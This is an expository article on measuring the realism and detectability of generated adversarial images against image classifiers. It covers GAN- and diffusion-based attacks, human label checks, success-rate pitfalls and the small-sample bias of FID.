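# Measuring the Realism and Detectability of Generated Adversarial Images

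## What generated adversarial images are, and what has to be measured

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong but a person would easily get right. In image classification, it has usually been a photograph with small changes to its pixels. For example, people still see a stop sign, but the classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, gives it a different label. Researchers build such images to find out where classifiers fail and whether defences work. The classifier that the attacker wants to fool is called the victim model, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it gives a wrong label.

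Most attacks limit how far each pixel can change. Under a limit of 8/255, for instance, no colour value may move by more than eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files. Since about 2018, a growing group of attacks has dropped this limit and used generative models instead. The first of these used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair an image generator with a network that learns to detect its output. Later ones used diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. The resulting images may differ from any existing photograph in every pixel, so researchers have to show that they still look right to people.

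### The definition, and what the pixel limit used to settle

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the definition on which later work builds. Take an oracle $o$ that returns the label people would give to an image, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people. For a classifier $f$, the unrestricted adversarial examples are

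$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\},$$

that is, all realistic-looking images on which people and the classifier disagree. The formula contains no original photograph and no distance. The older, perturbation-based kind needs both: some labelled photograph that the classifier gets right must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the adversarial image, and people must see the same class in the two. Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with a stop sign. Under the old rules an attacker puts stickers on an existing sign. Under the new ones the attacker may manufacture another sign, in a different font or size, as long as drivers still recognise it.

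When an attack starts from a labelled photograph and stays within a small pixel limit $\epsilon$, the change usually doesn't alter what people see, so the image keeps its label and still looks like a photograph. However, *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that perturbations within the usual limits can show up as visible high-frequency noise. Even then, anyone can compute the distance from the original and check that it is within the limit. Without the limit, $o(x)$ is unknown until somebody looks at the image.

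Song and colleagues attacked two handwritten-digit classifiers that came with mathematical certificates. If each pixel changed by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, no attack could succeed on more than 35.0% of digits against one classifier or 5.8% against the other. For each classifier, they generated 1,000 images per digit, all of which it misclassified by design. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled the images, and they saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. This does not contradict the certificates, which cover only small changes to an image. The workers did not see the intended digit in the remaining 11 to 13%, and counting the classifier's errors would not have separated these images from the rest.

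Later papers have changed the definition in a way that makes this easier to miss. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) count an image as adversarial when $f(x)$ differs from $y$, where $y$ is the label the attacker requested from the generator rather than the oracle's label. Suppose an attacker requests a mushroom, but the attack pushes the generator into producing a snail. A classifier that outputs "snail" is right, so the image is not adversarial by Song's definition, yet the attack counts as a success under the *AdvDiff* definition. Dai and colleagues call these flipped-label images and warn that the attack success rate cannot reveal them. They propose reporting generation quality too, which would catch distorted images but not a sharp, well-drawn snail.

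Ordinary photographs can also satisfy the definition. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that relies on ocean scenery to recognise sharks and so misclassifies a photograph of a shark lying on sand. Such a photograph does not have to be shown to be realistic, and the paper treats these natural errors as the standard that generated adversarial images should approach.

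### Editing a photograph

To make an edited adversarial image, an attacker starts with a real photograph, converts it into a generative model's internal representation, and then converts it back into an image. Chen and colleagues' method, for example, uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that works on a compressed code called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

1. The attacker runs the denoising process backwards for a few steps, with a deterministic procedure called DDIM inversion. The photograph's latent becomes slightly noisy, in such a way that denoising it again gives back nearly the same picture.
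2. The attacker changes the noisy latent, denoises it, feeds the result to a classifier and computes which change would raise the classifier's error. Repeating this many times produces a latent whose decoded image the classifier gets wrong.
3. Two further terms steer the search. One spreads the diffusion model's attention evenly over the picture, away from the object that the label names, on the theory that an image which misleads the diffusion model will mislead other classifiers too. The other keeps the model's self-attention maps, which record the layout of the scene, close to those of an untouched copy.
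4. The decoder turns the final latent into an image.

When only a few steps are inverted, the latent still largely determines the image, which leaves little room for an attack. Inverting more steps gives the attack more room, but the latent gets closer to pure noise and the image can lose its content. The usual setting is 20 denoising steps, and the attack changes only the last five.

Inversion is also imperfect. Chen and colleagues add an extra optimisation to get a good reconstruction of the photograph before attacking it. A careful evaluator therefore also runs the same photograph through the same pipeline with the attack switched off, as a control. Without this control, the evaluator cannot tell whether a poor score comes from the attack or from the model's reconstruction.

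### Synthesising from a label

A synthesised adversarial image is generated from scratch, not made by altering a photograph. Song and colleagues trained a GAN whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes random noise $z$ and a class label $y$ and returns a picture of that class. They then searched for a value of $z$ by minimising a loss with three parts. The main part favours images that the victim model assigns to the wrong target class. The second keeps $z$ near a random starting point, because otherwise the search might return the same picture every time. The third favours images that a separate classifier, trained along with the GAN, still assigns to $y$. This classifier stands in for human judgement, and the 11 to 13% failure rate on digits indicates how well it did so.

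Dai and colleagues do the same job with a diffusion model. Starting from noise and a label, they let the model take an ordinary denoising step and then add a small push:

$$\text{push} = s\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_x \log P(a \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the still noisy picture after the ordinary step, $a$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability the victim model gives that class, $s$ sets the strength of the push, and $\sigma$ is the noise level at that step. The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the direction of change to the picture that raises this probability fastest. Once a picture is complete, Dai and colleagues use the victim model's output on it to adjust the starting noise, then run the process again. They argue that many small pushes disturb the generator less than one strong change to a GAN's input, because GANs are very sensitive to such changes.

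An evaluator can check more about an edited image than a synthesised one, because an edited image has an original to compare it with and a label to start from, while a synthesised image has only the label that somebody typed in.

### The attacks that recur in published evaluations

Most of the descriptions below come from two studies. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), people rated images from six attacks. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attacks with a range of earlier ones.

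| Attack | Starts from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| U-GAN | a label | Searches a GAN's input noise for an image that the victim model gets wrong; the name is Dai and colleagues' for the method of Song and colleagues |
| AdvDiff | a label | Pushes each denoising step towards a chosen wrong class |
| NatADiff | a label | Steers denoising towards pictures that combine features of the true class and a wrong one |
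| ACA | a photograph | Inverts the photograph into a diffusion latent and optimises the latent against a classifier |
| AdvPP | a photograph | Samples from the product of two distributions, one favouring a wrong label and one favouring closeness to the original |
| APA | a photograph | Combines classifier gradients from several diffusion steps; its variants are APA-SG and APA-GC |
| SemanticAdv | a photograph | Shifts hue and saturation and leaves brightness alone |
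| cAdv | a photograph | Recolours regions with a colourisation network |
| NCF | a photograph | Recolours segments with colours drawn from realistic distributions |

The last three change only colours and serve as comparisons for the generative attacks. SemanticAdv here means Hosseini and Poovendran's method, not the attack of the same name by Qiu and colleagues, which edits attributes such as hair colour in portraits.

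Success rates for these attacks depend on the victim model and on the attacker's access to it. Fazlija and colleagues ran NCF against a ResNet-50 classifier that its developers had hardened by training it on attacked images. NCF succeeded on 92.2% of photographs, more than any other attack in the study. Chen, Cheng and colleagues instead made NCF images on one classifier and tested them on others. These victims kept an average accuracy of 58.4%, the lowest for any transfer attack in that study. Accuracy after an attack also reflects errors that the victims make without one. The same victims classified only 89.4% of the clean photographs correctly, so their error rate before any attack was 10.6%, about a quarter of the 41.6% error rate after NCF.

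### Two methods called DiffAttack

Two teams published an attack named DiffAttack in 2023, and the methods have little in common. DiffAttack (Chen), by Chen and colleagues, edits photographs without a pixel limit to fool classifiers other than the one used in the search. DiffAttack (Kang), by Kang, Song and Li (2023), attacks classifiers protected by purification. In this defence, the defender adds noise to each incoming image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, hoping that any adversarial perturbation disappears along with the noise. The main difficulty for the attack is that the gradient tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through the many denoising steps. Kang and colleagues address this with a loss that pushes the images at intermediate denoising steps away from their counterparts in the noising phase.

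In DiffAttack (Chen), the diffusion model makes the adversarial image, while in DiffAttack (Kang) it defends the victim model. DiffAttack (Kang) also limits the change to each pixel to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so its images are not unrestricted adversarial examples.

Citations do not always make clear which method a study ran. Chen, Cheng and colleagues clearly mean DiffAttack (Chen), since they describe an attack that distracts the diffusion model's attention and they borrow that attack's inversion procedure. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) also uses the name for Chen's method. Dai and colleagues use the official code of a "DiffAttack" as a baseline, and its position between Carlini and Croce in their alphabetical reference list suggests that it is Chen's.

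In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues cite Kang and describe Kang's loss, but the settings they list match DiffAttack (Chen): 20 denoising steps with the attack starting at step 15, and separate weights for a cross-attention loss and a self-attention loss. Kang's objective contains no attention losses. The SCOOTER ratings for "DiffAttack" are therefore almost certainly ratings of DiffAttack (Chen).

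### The questions an evaluator has to answer

Once the victim model has mislabeled an image, the evaluator has to find out several separate things about the image, each with different tools.

| Question | Applies to | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Label validity: do people still see the class that the image is supposed to show? | all images | People choose a label, and the majority decides |
| Realism: do people take the image for an unmodified photograph? | all images | Human ratings or real-or-fake choices, with an equivalence test; FID and related distances; no-reference scores such as NIQE, BRISQUE, NIMA and MUSIQ |
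| Source fidelity: how closely does the image match the photograph it came from? | edited images only | Full-reference scores such as SSIM and LPIPS |
| Does an AI-image detector flag it? | all images | AUROC of a classifier that separates generated images from photographs |
| Does an adversarial-input detector flag it? | all images | AUROC of a test for inputs built to mislead a classifier |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of adversarial images with a reference set of real ones, and lower scores are better. A no-reference score needs only the image being judged, while a full-reference score also needs the original. An equivalence test checks whether two average ratings differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

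A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. Most of the digits that Song and colleagues generated had valid labels, but in the test against the first certified classifier, workers who saw a generated digit beside a real one picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The flipped-label snail may look entirely real and still show the wrong class. Fazlija and colleagues report that ACA images only vaguely resemble the photographs they came from, yet people rated them as more real than the images from three of the other five attacks, though still as modified on average.

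The two kinds of detector need separate rows because they respond to different things. An AI-image detector may flag an image simply because it went through a diffusion model, with or without an attack, which is another reason to score the unattacked control. An adversarial-input detector looks for the effect of the attack, which synthesis from a label does not necessarily hide. Collins and colleagues compared images made with and without guidance like AdvDiff's and found the difference so small that it amounted to an ordinary constrained perturbation of an image the model would have generated anyway.

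## Choosing the images to score and checking that they still show their class

Every score in an evaluation depends on which images the evaluator includes. Before computing any scores, the evaluator has to decide whether to count failed attempts, which victim model to attack and how strongly, how many images to generate, and in what form to store them. Published studies make these choices differently, and the differences can change which attack scores best.

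### Successful images or every attempt

In an invented example, two attacks edit the same 1,000 photographs. Attack A fools the victim classifier on 950 of them and attack B on 400. An evaluator who scores only the successes compares 950 images with 400, and that difference in number alone shifts FID. The two sets also hold different kinds of photographs. B probably succeeded on photographs already close to the classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, so a slight edit was enough. A's set contains most of those photographs and several hundred others that needed heavier editing. B can therefore get the better average score even if A does less damage to every photograph on which both succeeded.

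Scoring every attempt puts the same photographs on both sides of the comparison, but it favors attacks that do very little. Chen, Cheng and colleagues adjust a photograph's diffusion latent using the class probabilities that the victim classifier returns, and they limit how far each adjustment can move any number in the latent. At a limit of 0.02, the two victims in one of their tests still classified 78.9% of the images correctly, and the FID was 57.7, compared with 57.8 for the untouched photographs. At a limit of 0.1, accuracy fell to 22.4% and FID rose to 59.9. The weaker setting scored about the same as no attack largely because it failed on most photographs.

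Some attacks select images as part of generating them. The AdvDiff algorithm keeps an image only if the victim model assigns it the attacker's target class. NatADiff retries failed attempts with stronger guidance and stops at the first success, so the images that were hardest to make adversarial receive the strongest guidance. An evaluator who receives only the finished images from such a method cannot tell how many attempts they took.

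It is safest to report the success rate over all attempts and then score two sets of images: every attempt, and the photographs on which all the compared attacks succeeded. The second set allows a comparison on the same photographs, but it over-represents those that are easy to attack, so it should not be used alone. Synthesised images have no source photographs to match, so the nearest equivalent is to use the same number of images per class and, where two attacks share a generator, the same starting noise.

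Photographs that the victim misclassifies without any attack should be excluded before the experiment starts. Collins and colleagues define success as the share of misclassified images, so their clean photographs already have a success rate of 2.9% to 10.9%, depending on the victim. For synthesised images, the victim's error rate on the unattacked control accounts for errors that the attack didn't cause.

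### Which victim, and how strong an attack

Which images count as successes depends on the victim model. Collins and colleagues made DiffAttack (Chen) images using a ResNet-50 classifier, which misclassified 92.5% of them. ViT-H, a much larger, transformer-based classifier, misclassified 28.4% of the same images. An evaluator who keeps only successes would therefore score more than three times as many images with ResNet-50 as the victim as with ViT-H, even though the attack is the same.

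The ranking of attacks by success rate can also change with the classifier. Dai and colleagues tested a version of Song's GAN method built on BigGAN, a large image generator, alongside a "DiffAttack" that is probably Chen's. The GAN method had the higher success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 (96.8% versus 92.8%) but the lower one against a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images (81.5% versus 88.4%). AdvDiff's success rate fell from 99.8% on the ordinary classifier to 41.6% with a purification defence in front of it.

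The right classifier to attack depends on the paper's claim. A paper about weaknesses in ordinary classifiers can attack an ordinary one, but a paper about breaking defences needs to attack a defended one. Attacks often have to change an image more to fool a defended classifier, so realism results for one kind may not hold for the other. The SCOOTER ratings, for instance, come from attacks on a defended ResNet-50, so they may not apply to attacks on ordinary classifiers.

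The choice of images to score also depends on whether the attack makes one set for all victims or a separate set for each. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tailor their images to the victim, so their reported FID is an average over eleven runs, each with a different image set. The transfer attacks in the same comparison make their images on a stand-in classifier, without using the victim.

Most attacks also let the user set their strength freely. In the same study, raising the number of queries per denoising step from 30 to 240 lowered the victim models' accuracy from 53.9% to 7.4%. Inverting nine steps of the diffusion process instead of one lowered it from 45.8% to 18.3%. With AdvDiff, Dai and colleagues set the strength of the push at 0.7 for ImageNet photographs and show that a value of 10 tends to produce noisy textures. If a paper reports only one setting, readers cannot know whether a rival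 attack would look better or worse at a comparable strength.

### Comparing attacks at matched success rates

The remedy is to tune the attacks until they succeed about equally often before comparing their images. Chen, Cheng and colleagues did this for two versions of their attack on ResNet-50. The alternating version adjusts the latent after every denoising step, while the fixed-step version uses all its queries to adjust the starting latent. Lower values in the last two columns are better for the attack.

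| Version | Limit on latent change | Victim accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0.1 | 21.6% | 59.8 |
| Fixed-step | 0.1 | 34.5% | 58.6 |
| Alternating | 0.07 | 36.1% | 58.3 |
| Fixed-step | 0.15 | 20.9% | 58.9 |

At the same limit of 0.1, the fixed-step version has the better FID, but it also fools the victim less often. Matched at roughly 35% accuracy, the alternating version is ahead by 0.3. Matched at roughly 21%, the fixed-step version is ahead by 0.9. Neither gap is large, and the winner changes with the level at which one matches, so a careful evaluator would match at two or three levels instead of one. (The main advantage of alternating turned out to be speed, since it took between a quarter and a fifth of the time.)

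Song and colleagues tested whether an ordinary pixel-limited attack with a higher limit would do as well as their GAN attack, using settings that roughly matched the two attacks' success rates. The ordinary attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps to increase the classifier's error. They raised its limit from 0.1 to 0.31 for one certified classifier and to 0.2 for the other. PGD then succeeded 86.0% of the time on the first classifier and 83.5% on the second, compared with 86.6% and 88.8% for the GAN attack. When workers saw an adversarial digit beside a real one, they picked out the PGD digit 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN digit 76.8% and 78.2% of the time.

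If PGD had stayed at 0.1, its digits would have looked cleaner, but the certificates guarantee that most of them would have failed. The match is imperfect because PGD is about five points weaker against the second classifier, which if anything makes its images look better in the comparison. The two success rates also measure different things, since the GAN figure is the share of digits that passed the label vote.

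### How many images, and why to score the saved file

Studies have used from dozens to many thousands of images. Dai and colleagues showed participants in a small label study 50 digits per attack, Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per run, and Song and colleagues made 10,000 per certified classifier. If 90% of 1,000 images keep their class, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way. With 100 images it is about 5.9, which is wider than many of the gaps that papers report between attacks. FID needs more images than a simple proportion like this one.

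Changing an adversarial image's size or file format can undo the attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared their method with Latent-HSJA, an attack that uses only the victim model's predicted label, not its probabilities. Latent-HSJA starts from a picture that the victim puts in a different class and follows the decision boundary towards the photograph under attack, so its results end up on the boundary. The attack computes with fractional colour values, but an ordinary image file has 8 bits per colour channel, or 256 levels. Saving the image rounds each value by up to half a level, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change is invisible, but because the images lay on the boundary, it returned many of them to their original class.

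Extra queries brought the images closer to the original photographs, which improved their FID but left fewer that still fooled ResNet-50. With 360 queries per image, ResNet-50 classified 37.9% of the saved images correctly, and the FID was 67.5. With 7,200 queries, accuracy rose to 45.2% and FID improved to 60.9. An evaluator who tested ResNet-50 on the unrounded values in memory but measured FID on the saved files would have combined the success rate of one set of images with the quality of another.

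Evaluators should therefore save every image, load it again, run the victim on the loaded file, and use that file for every score, rating and detector test. Real photographs and unattacked controls should go through the same steps. This accounts for rounding as well as JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels. Collins and colleagues note that crops, rotations and translations lower the success rates of common pixel-limited attacks, and an attack that leaves its images just across the decision boundary is likely to be fragile in the same way. If the generator's images are larger than the classifier's input, the shrinking should count as part of the victim, so that people and detectors judge the full-size file.

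### Asking people which class they see

Once the files are fixed, people have to label them. Song and colleagues showed each image to five Mechanical Turk workers. Each page had ten images, and under each image were a button for each possible label and an "N/A" button for images that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote became the image's label.

To check that the votes were reliable, they first ran the same task on real handwritten digits, where the majority matched the known label 99.6% of the time. This check takes little effort and is worth copying. Because the majority was so rarely wrong on real digits, most of the 11 to 13% of generated digits that failed the vote must have failed because of the images, not because the workers were careless.

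Workers saw a "1" in only 48.3% of the images that the generator had made as ones for the first certified classifier, and in 57.3% for the second. For every other digit, they saw the intended digit in at least 80.8% of the images. Leaving out the ones would raise the overall shares from 86.6% and 88.8% to about 90.8% and 92.3%. A label check should therefore report results for each class, since an attack may work well on most classes but fail on one.

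Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar check on images from StyleGAN. This generator takes two sets of inputs: style variables, which control things like viewpoint, furniture and colour, and noise variables, which control small details. The attack starts from an ordinary generated picture and changes either set step by step until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The check covered 4,800 images of ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats, with 200 images per class for each type of change. Three workers labelled each image, and the majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of images overall, 99.7% for the noise changes and 98.7% for the coarser style changes. Workers put a few images in another class or could not recognise them.

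The result is so much better than for the digits because StyleGAN is a stronger generator than the one Song used, the attacked classifier was an ordinary one instead of a certified one, and the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. When any wrong class counts as success, the attack takes an average of 6.8 steps for style and 3.7 for noise. Poursaeed and colleagues say that further steps would make the attack stronger, but the 99.2% was not measured on images made with those extra steps.

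The vote also left out their portraits, which the classifier had to label as men or women, and covered only the scenes, cars and cats. They remark that the attack on portraits sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine, which changes the evidence people use to assign the label.

A vote works best when the classes are easy to tell apart. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly for that reason, and avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, two common sets of small pictures, which they considered more ambiguous. Brown, Carlini and colleagues launched a 2018 contest on unrestricted adversarial examples in which the task was to tell birds from bicycles. When classes differ that much and people still disagree about a label, the picture is almost certainly unclear.

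People find it harder to check labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds that most people cannot name. In a test with cars and cats, Poursaeed and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting every relevant ImageNet class as correct. An evaluator can do the same in a vote by offering broader groups of classes, as long as the victim's answer counts as wrong only when it falls outside the correct group.

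Images that mix classes are harder to handle. NatADiff prompts its generator with the names of both the true class and the wrong one, aiming for an image in which a person still sees the true class. In one of its examples, the true class is burger and the wrong class is banana. Workers who must choose one label may choose "burger" even when a banana is plainly visible, and a classifier that answers "banana" is then not obviously wrong. The form should therefore include a "more than one of these" option. Evaluators should also decide in advance how to treat images with no majority label, which can occur with either three or five voters. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice.

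### The "true" success rate

The vote then has to feed back into the success rate. Dai and colleagues use the phrase "true ASR" (attack success rate) for the idea that images which no longer show their class should not count. In its simplest form,

$$\text{true success} = \text{nominal success} \times (1 - m),$$

where $m$ is the share of the successful images in which people no longer see the intended class. Suppose that an attack makes 1,000 images and the victim gets 950 of them wrong, a nominal rate of 95%. If people find that 20% of those 950 show something else, 190 drop out and 760 remain. The true rate is 76%.

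$m$ is measured only on the successes because a rate for all 1,000 images would not determine how many of the 950 successes are mislabelled. If the evaluator found that 20% of all the images were mislabelled, between 150 and 200 of the successes could be mislabelled, and the true success rate could be anywhere from 75% to 80%.

Dai and colleagues instead inferred the rate from two scores for whole sets of images: precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, roughly the share of real images that the generated ones cover. They read a drop in precision as poor quality and a rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels. For the BigGAN attack, precision fell from 0.95 to 0.81 and recall rose from 0.21 to 0.35, which fits this reading. But for the same attack built on SAGAN, an earlier generator, precision rose from 0.50 to 0.58 while FID got worse. Neither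 score checks individual images against their labels, so neither can supply $m$.

In a small user study, 20 participants looked for flipped labels among 50 digits from each attack. They reported a flipped label in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN method and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. The nominal success rates on an ordinary digit classifier were 88.5% and 94.2%. If the successful attacks have flipped labels at the same rates, the true success rates are about 51% and 85%, and the gap between the methods grows from about six points to 34.

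The 42.5% is surprisingly high compared with the 11 to 13% that Song and colleagues found for the same method on the same kind of digit. The victim models and trained generators differed, but the question probably mattered too. Song's workers were asked which digit they saw, with an "N/A" button for images that were not legitimate, and a majority vote of five reduced the effect of stray answers. Dai's participants were looking for flipped labels, and every individual judgement counted. A neutral labelling task with a majority vote is a better basis for a true success rate, because people told to look for mistakes will find some in real digits too.

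If nobody has voted on whether the images still show their class, a high success rate can be partly due to flaws in the images. When Collins and colleagues used NatADiff to attack ViT-H with randomly chosen wrong classes as targets, the images fooled the nine victim models 73.2% of the time on average, the best result in their comparison. The images also had the worst FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 88.0, compared with 53.9 when the target was a class similar to the true one. Collins and colleagues attribute part of the success to visible artefacts, which "artificially inflate" the rate. Measuring how large that part is would require a label vote on those images.

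## Comparing sets of images with FID and related distances

A label vote shows whether people still see the right class, but an image can clearly show a mushroom and still look fake. Most papers first measure realism by computing a distance between two sets of images. This doesn't require an original for each image, so it works for synthesised adversarial images as well as edited ones. The most common such distance is FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to evaluate GANs.

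### How FID works

The evaluator runs every image in both sets through Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and reads off the numbers just before its final layer. There are 2,048 of these numbers per image, called features. For each set, the evaluator computes the average feature vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is then

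$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $r$ marks the reference set, $g$ marks the adversarial images, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first part is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows when the adversarial images differ from the reference as a group, for instance because they all have rougher textures. The second part compares the spreads. It is zero when the covariances match, and it grows when one set is more varied than the other or when different features vary together.

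With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 in the adversarial set. The means contribute $(0 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$ and the standard deviations contribute $(1 - 1.2)^2 = 0.04$, so the distance is 0.29.

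FID compares only the averages and covariances of image features, so two sets that agree on both score 0 even if their features have quite different distributions. It also ignores class labels, so a set full of flipped-label images can still score well.

### Why small sets score worse

FID is too high on average when it is computed from few images. Even if the adversarial images come from the same distribution as the reference, their sample mean differs slightly from the true mean in every feature. FID squares these errors, so they add up instead of cancelling. With $n$ images, this adds $\operatorname{Tr}(C_g)/n$ to the mean term on average.

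The covariance term can add much more. Suppose the 2,048 features are independent with variance 1, the generator is perfect, and the evaluator knows the reference mean and covariance exactly. The true FID is 0. With 1,000 images, the mean term adds about 2. But 1,000 points vary in at most 999 independent directions, so the sample covariance matrix is rank-deficient, with zero variance in the other 1,049 directions. Each of those directions adds $(1 - 0)^2 = 1$, so the perfect generator scores above 1,050. With 50,000 images it would score about 21.

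Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so the real bias is far smaller. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, measured an FID of 4.33 for StyleGAN on 50,000 images, and that total includes the bias. They also show that, to a good approximation,

$$\text{FID}_N = \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of generated images, $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited images, and $K$ depends on the generator. Since $K$ differs between generators, using the same number of images for each does not make a comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with identical architectures and found that one had the better FID at some values of $N$ and the other at other values.

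This could mislead someone comparing attacks. Suppose attack A has a true FID of 10 and a $K$ of 20,000, while attack B has a true FID of 12 and a $K$ of 10,000. On 1,000 images, A scores 30 and B scores 22, so B looks much better. On 10,000 images, A scores 12 and B scores 13, so A looks better. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the problem, because every repetition is too high by about the same amount. When Chong and Forsyth scored StyleGAN 50 times, the standard deviation was only 0.04.

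To remove the bias, they estimate $\text{FID}_\infty$ directly:

1. Generate 50,000 images.
2. Draw random samples of different sizes from them and compute 15 FIDs.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores plotted against $1/N$.
4. Read off the line's value at $1/N = 0$.

In a test, the same procedure closely predicted the FID of 100,000 images from 50,000. A rough estimate needs only two scores, since the formula gives $\text{FID}_\infty = 2\,\text{FID}_N - \text{FID}_{N/2}$.

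For attacks, the obstacle is the time needed to generate the images. Dai and colleagues report 9.2 seconds per AdvDiff image, so 50,000 images would take more than five days on one graphics processor. Chen, Cheng and colleagues measured 115 seconds per image for ACA, so the same number would take more than two months. Extrapolating from 1,000 images instead means fitting a line to samples of a few hundred, where the straight-line relation may no longer hold. It fails in the perfect-generator example, where the line that fits large samples gives a bias of about 10,500 for 100 images, but the actual bias cannot exceed about 4,100.

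### The score of the untouched photographs

Many published FIDs for edited images come from about 1,000 photographs and contain a large bias. Chen, Cheng and colleagues show this by scoring the photographs before any attack. They compare the 1,000 photographs in the ImageNet-Compatible dataset, a common benchmark for attacks, with the reference statistics (a stored mean and covariance) from DiffAttack (Chen). The unmodified photographs score 57.8. The score would be 0 if the statistics came from the same 1,000 photographs, so they must come from a different set.

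The table lists the study's diffusion baselines and the strongest unguided version of its own attack, Latent-ZOsignSGD with 720 queries per image. An unguided attack changes the diffusion latent but not the diffusion model's prompt. Accuracy is the average over eleven victim models, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Images | Victims' accuracy | FID | Above the untouched photographs |
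|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 89.4% | 57.8 | 0 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 12.1% | 59.6 | 1.8 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| APA-SG | 28.0% | 65.2 | 7.4 |
| DiffAttack (Chen) | 39.4% | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | 8.3 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 72.0 | 14.2 |

The baseline FID of 57.8 makes up 80% to 97% of each attack's score. It combines small-sample bias with real differences between the benchmark photographs and the reference images, and the number alone does not show how much each contributes. Compared with this baseline, the best attack's images look nearly as natural as photographs, as far as FID can measure that. Without the baseline, a reader might conclude that even these images are very unnatural, since generators often score below 20 on large samples.

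The floor also changes how large the gaps appear. APA-GC's raw score is only 21% higher than Latent-ZOsignSGD's, but after subtraction it is almost eight times as high. Neither ratio is reliable, because FID does not split into a fixed floor plus the damage done by the attack. In the one-feature example, suppose the untouched photographs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, so that they score 0.29 against the reference. An attack that raises the mean by 0.1 increases the score to 0.40, while one that lowers the mean by 0.1 reduces it to 0.20, which is lower, and so better, than the score of the untouched photographs.

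The square root of FID is a true distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between the APA-GC images and the untouched photographs must therefore lie between the difference and the sum of their distances to the reference. If 72.0 is the score of a single set of images, the FID between the APA-GC images and the photographs could be anything from 0.8 to about 259. Subtracting the scores gives 14.2, which is only one value in that range.

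The study's own six unguided attacks score between 57.6 and 62.7, and the lowest score, from Latent-SimBA, is 0.2 below the floor. This does not show that the attack makes photographs more realistic. Latent-SimBA is the weakest of the six and left the victims' average accuracy at 70.8% or more. The 0.2 gap is small, though it is larger than the variation of about 0.1 in FID that Chen, Cheng and colleagues found when they reran Latent-ZOsignSGD with different random seeds. Their check measures variation from the attack's randomness, but not from the choice of photographs. To measure that, an evaluator can draw several random subsets of the photographs, score every attack on each one, and see whether the ranking holds.

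For synthesised images, the corresponding baseline is the unattacked control from the same generator. Dai and colleagues report it for each of their generators, along with the percentage by which the attack raises FID:

| Generator | FID without attack | Attack | FID with attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | 41.9 | U-GAN | 52.8 | 10.9 (26%) |
| BigGAN | 19.3 | U-GAN | 25.4 | 6.1 (31%) |
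| Latent diffusion model | 12.3 | AdvDiff | 16.2 | 3.9 (31%) |

The attack on SAGAN looks mildest in percentage terms, although it raised FID by the most points and ended with the worst FID. Percentages are divided by the baseline, so the same increase looks smaller for a poor generator, whose FID is already high. Papers should report FID with and without the attack and let readers compare the two.

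### How the reference set changes the meaning of the score

FID measures how close a set of images is to a reference set that the evaluator chooses. If the reference set consists of the photographs that the attack edited, lightly edited images are already close to it. An attack that changed nothing would score 0, while a completely different set of real photographs would get a high score.

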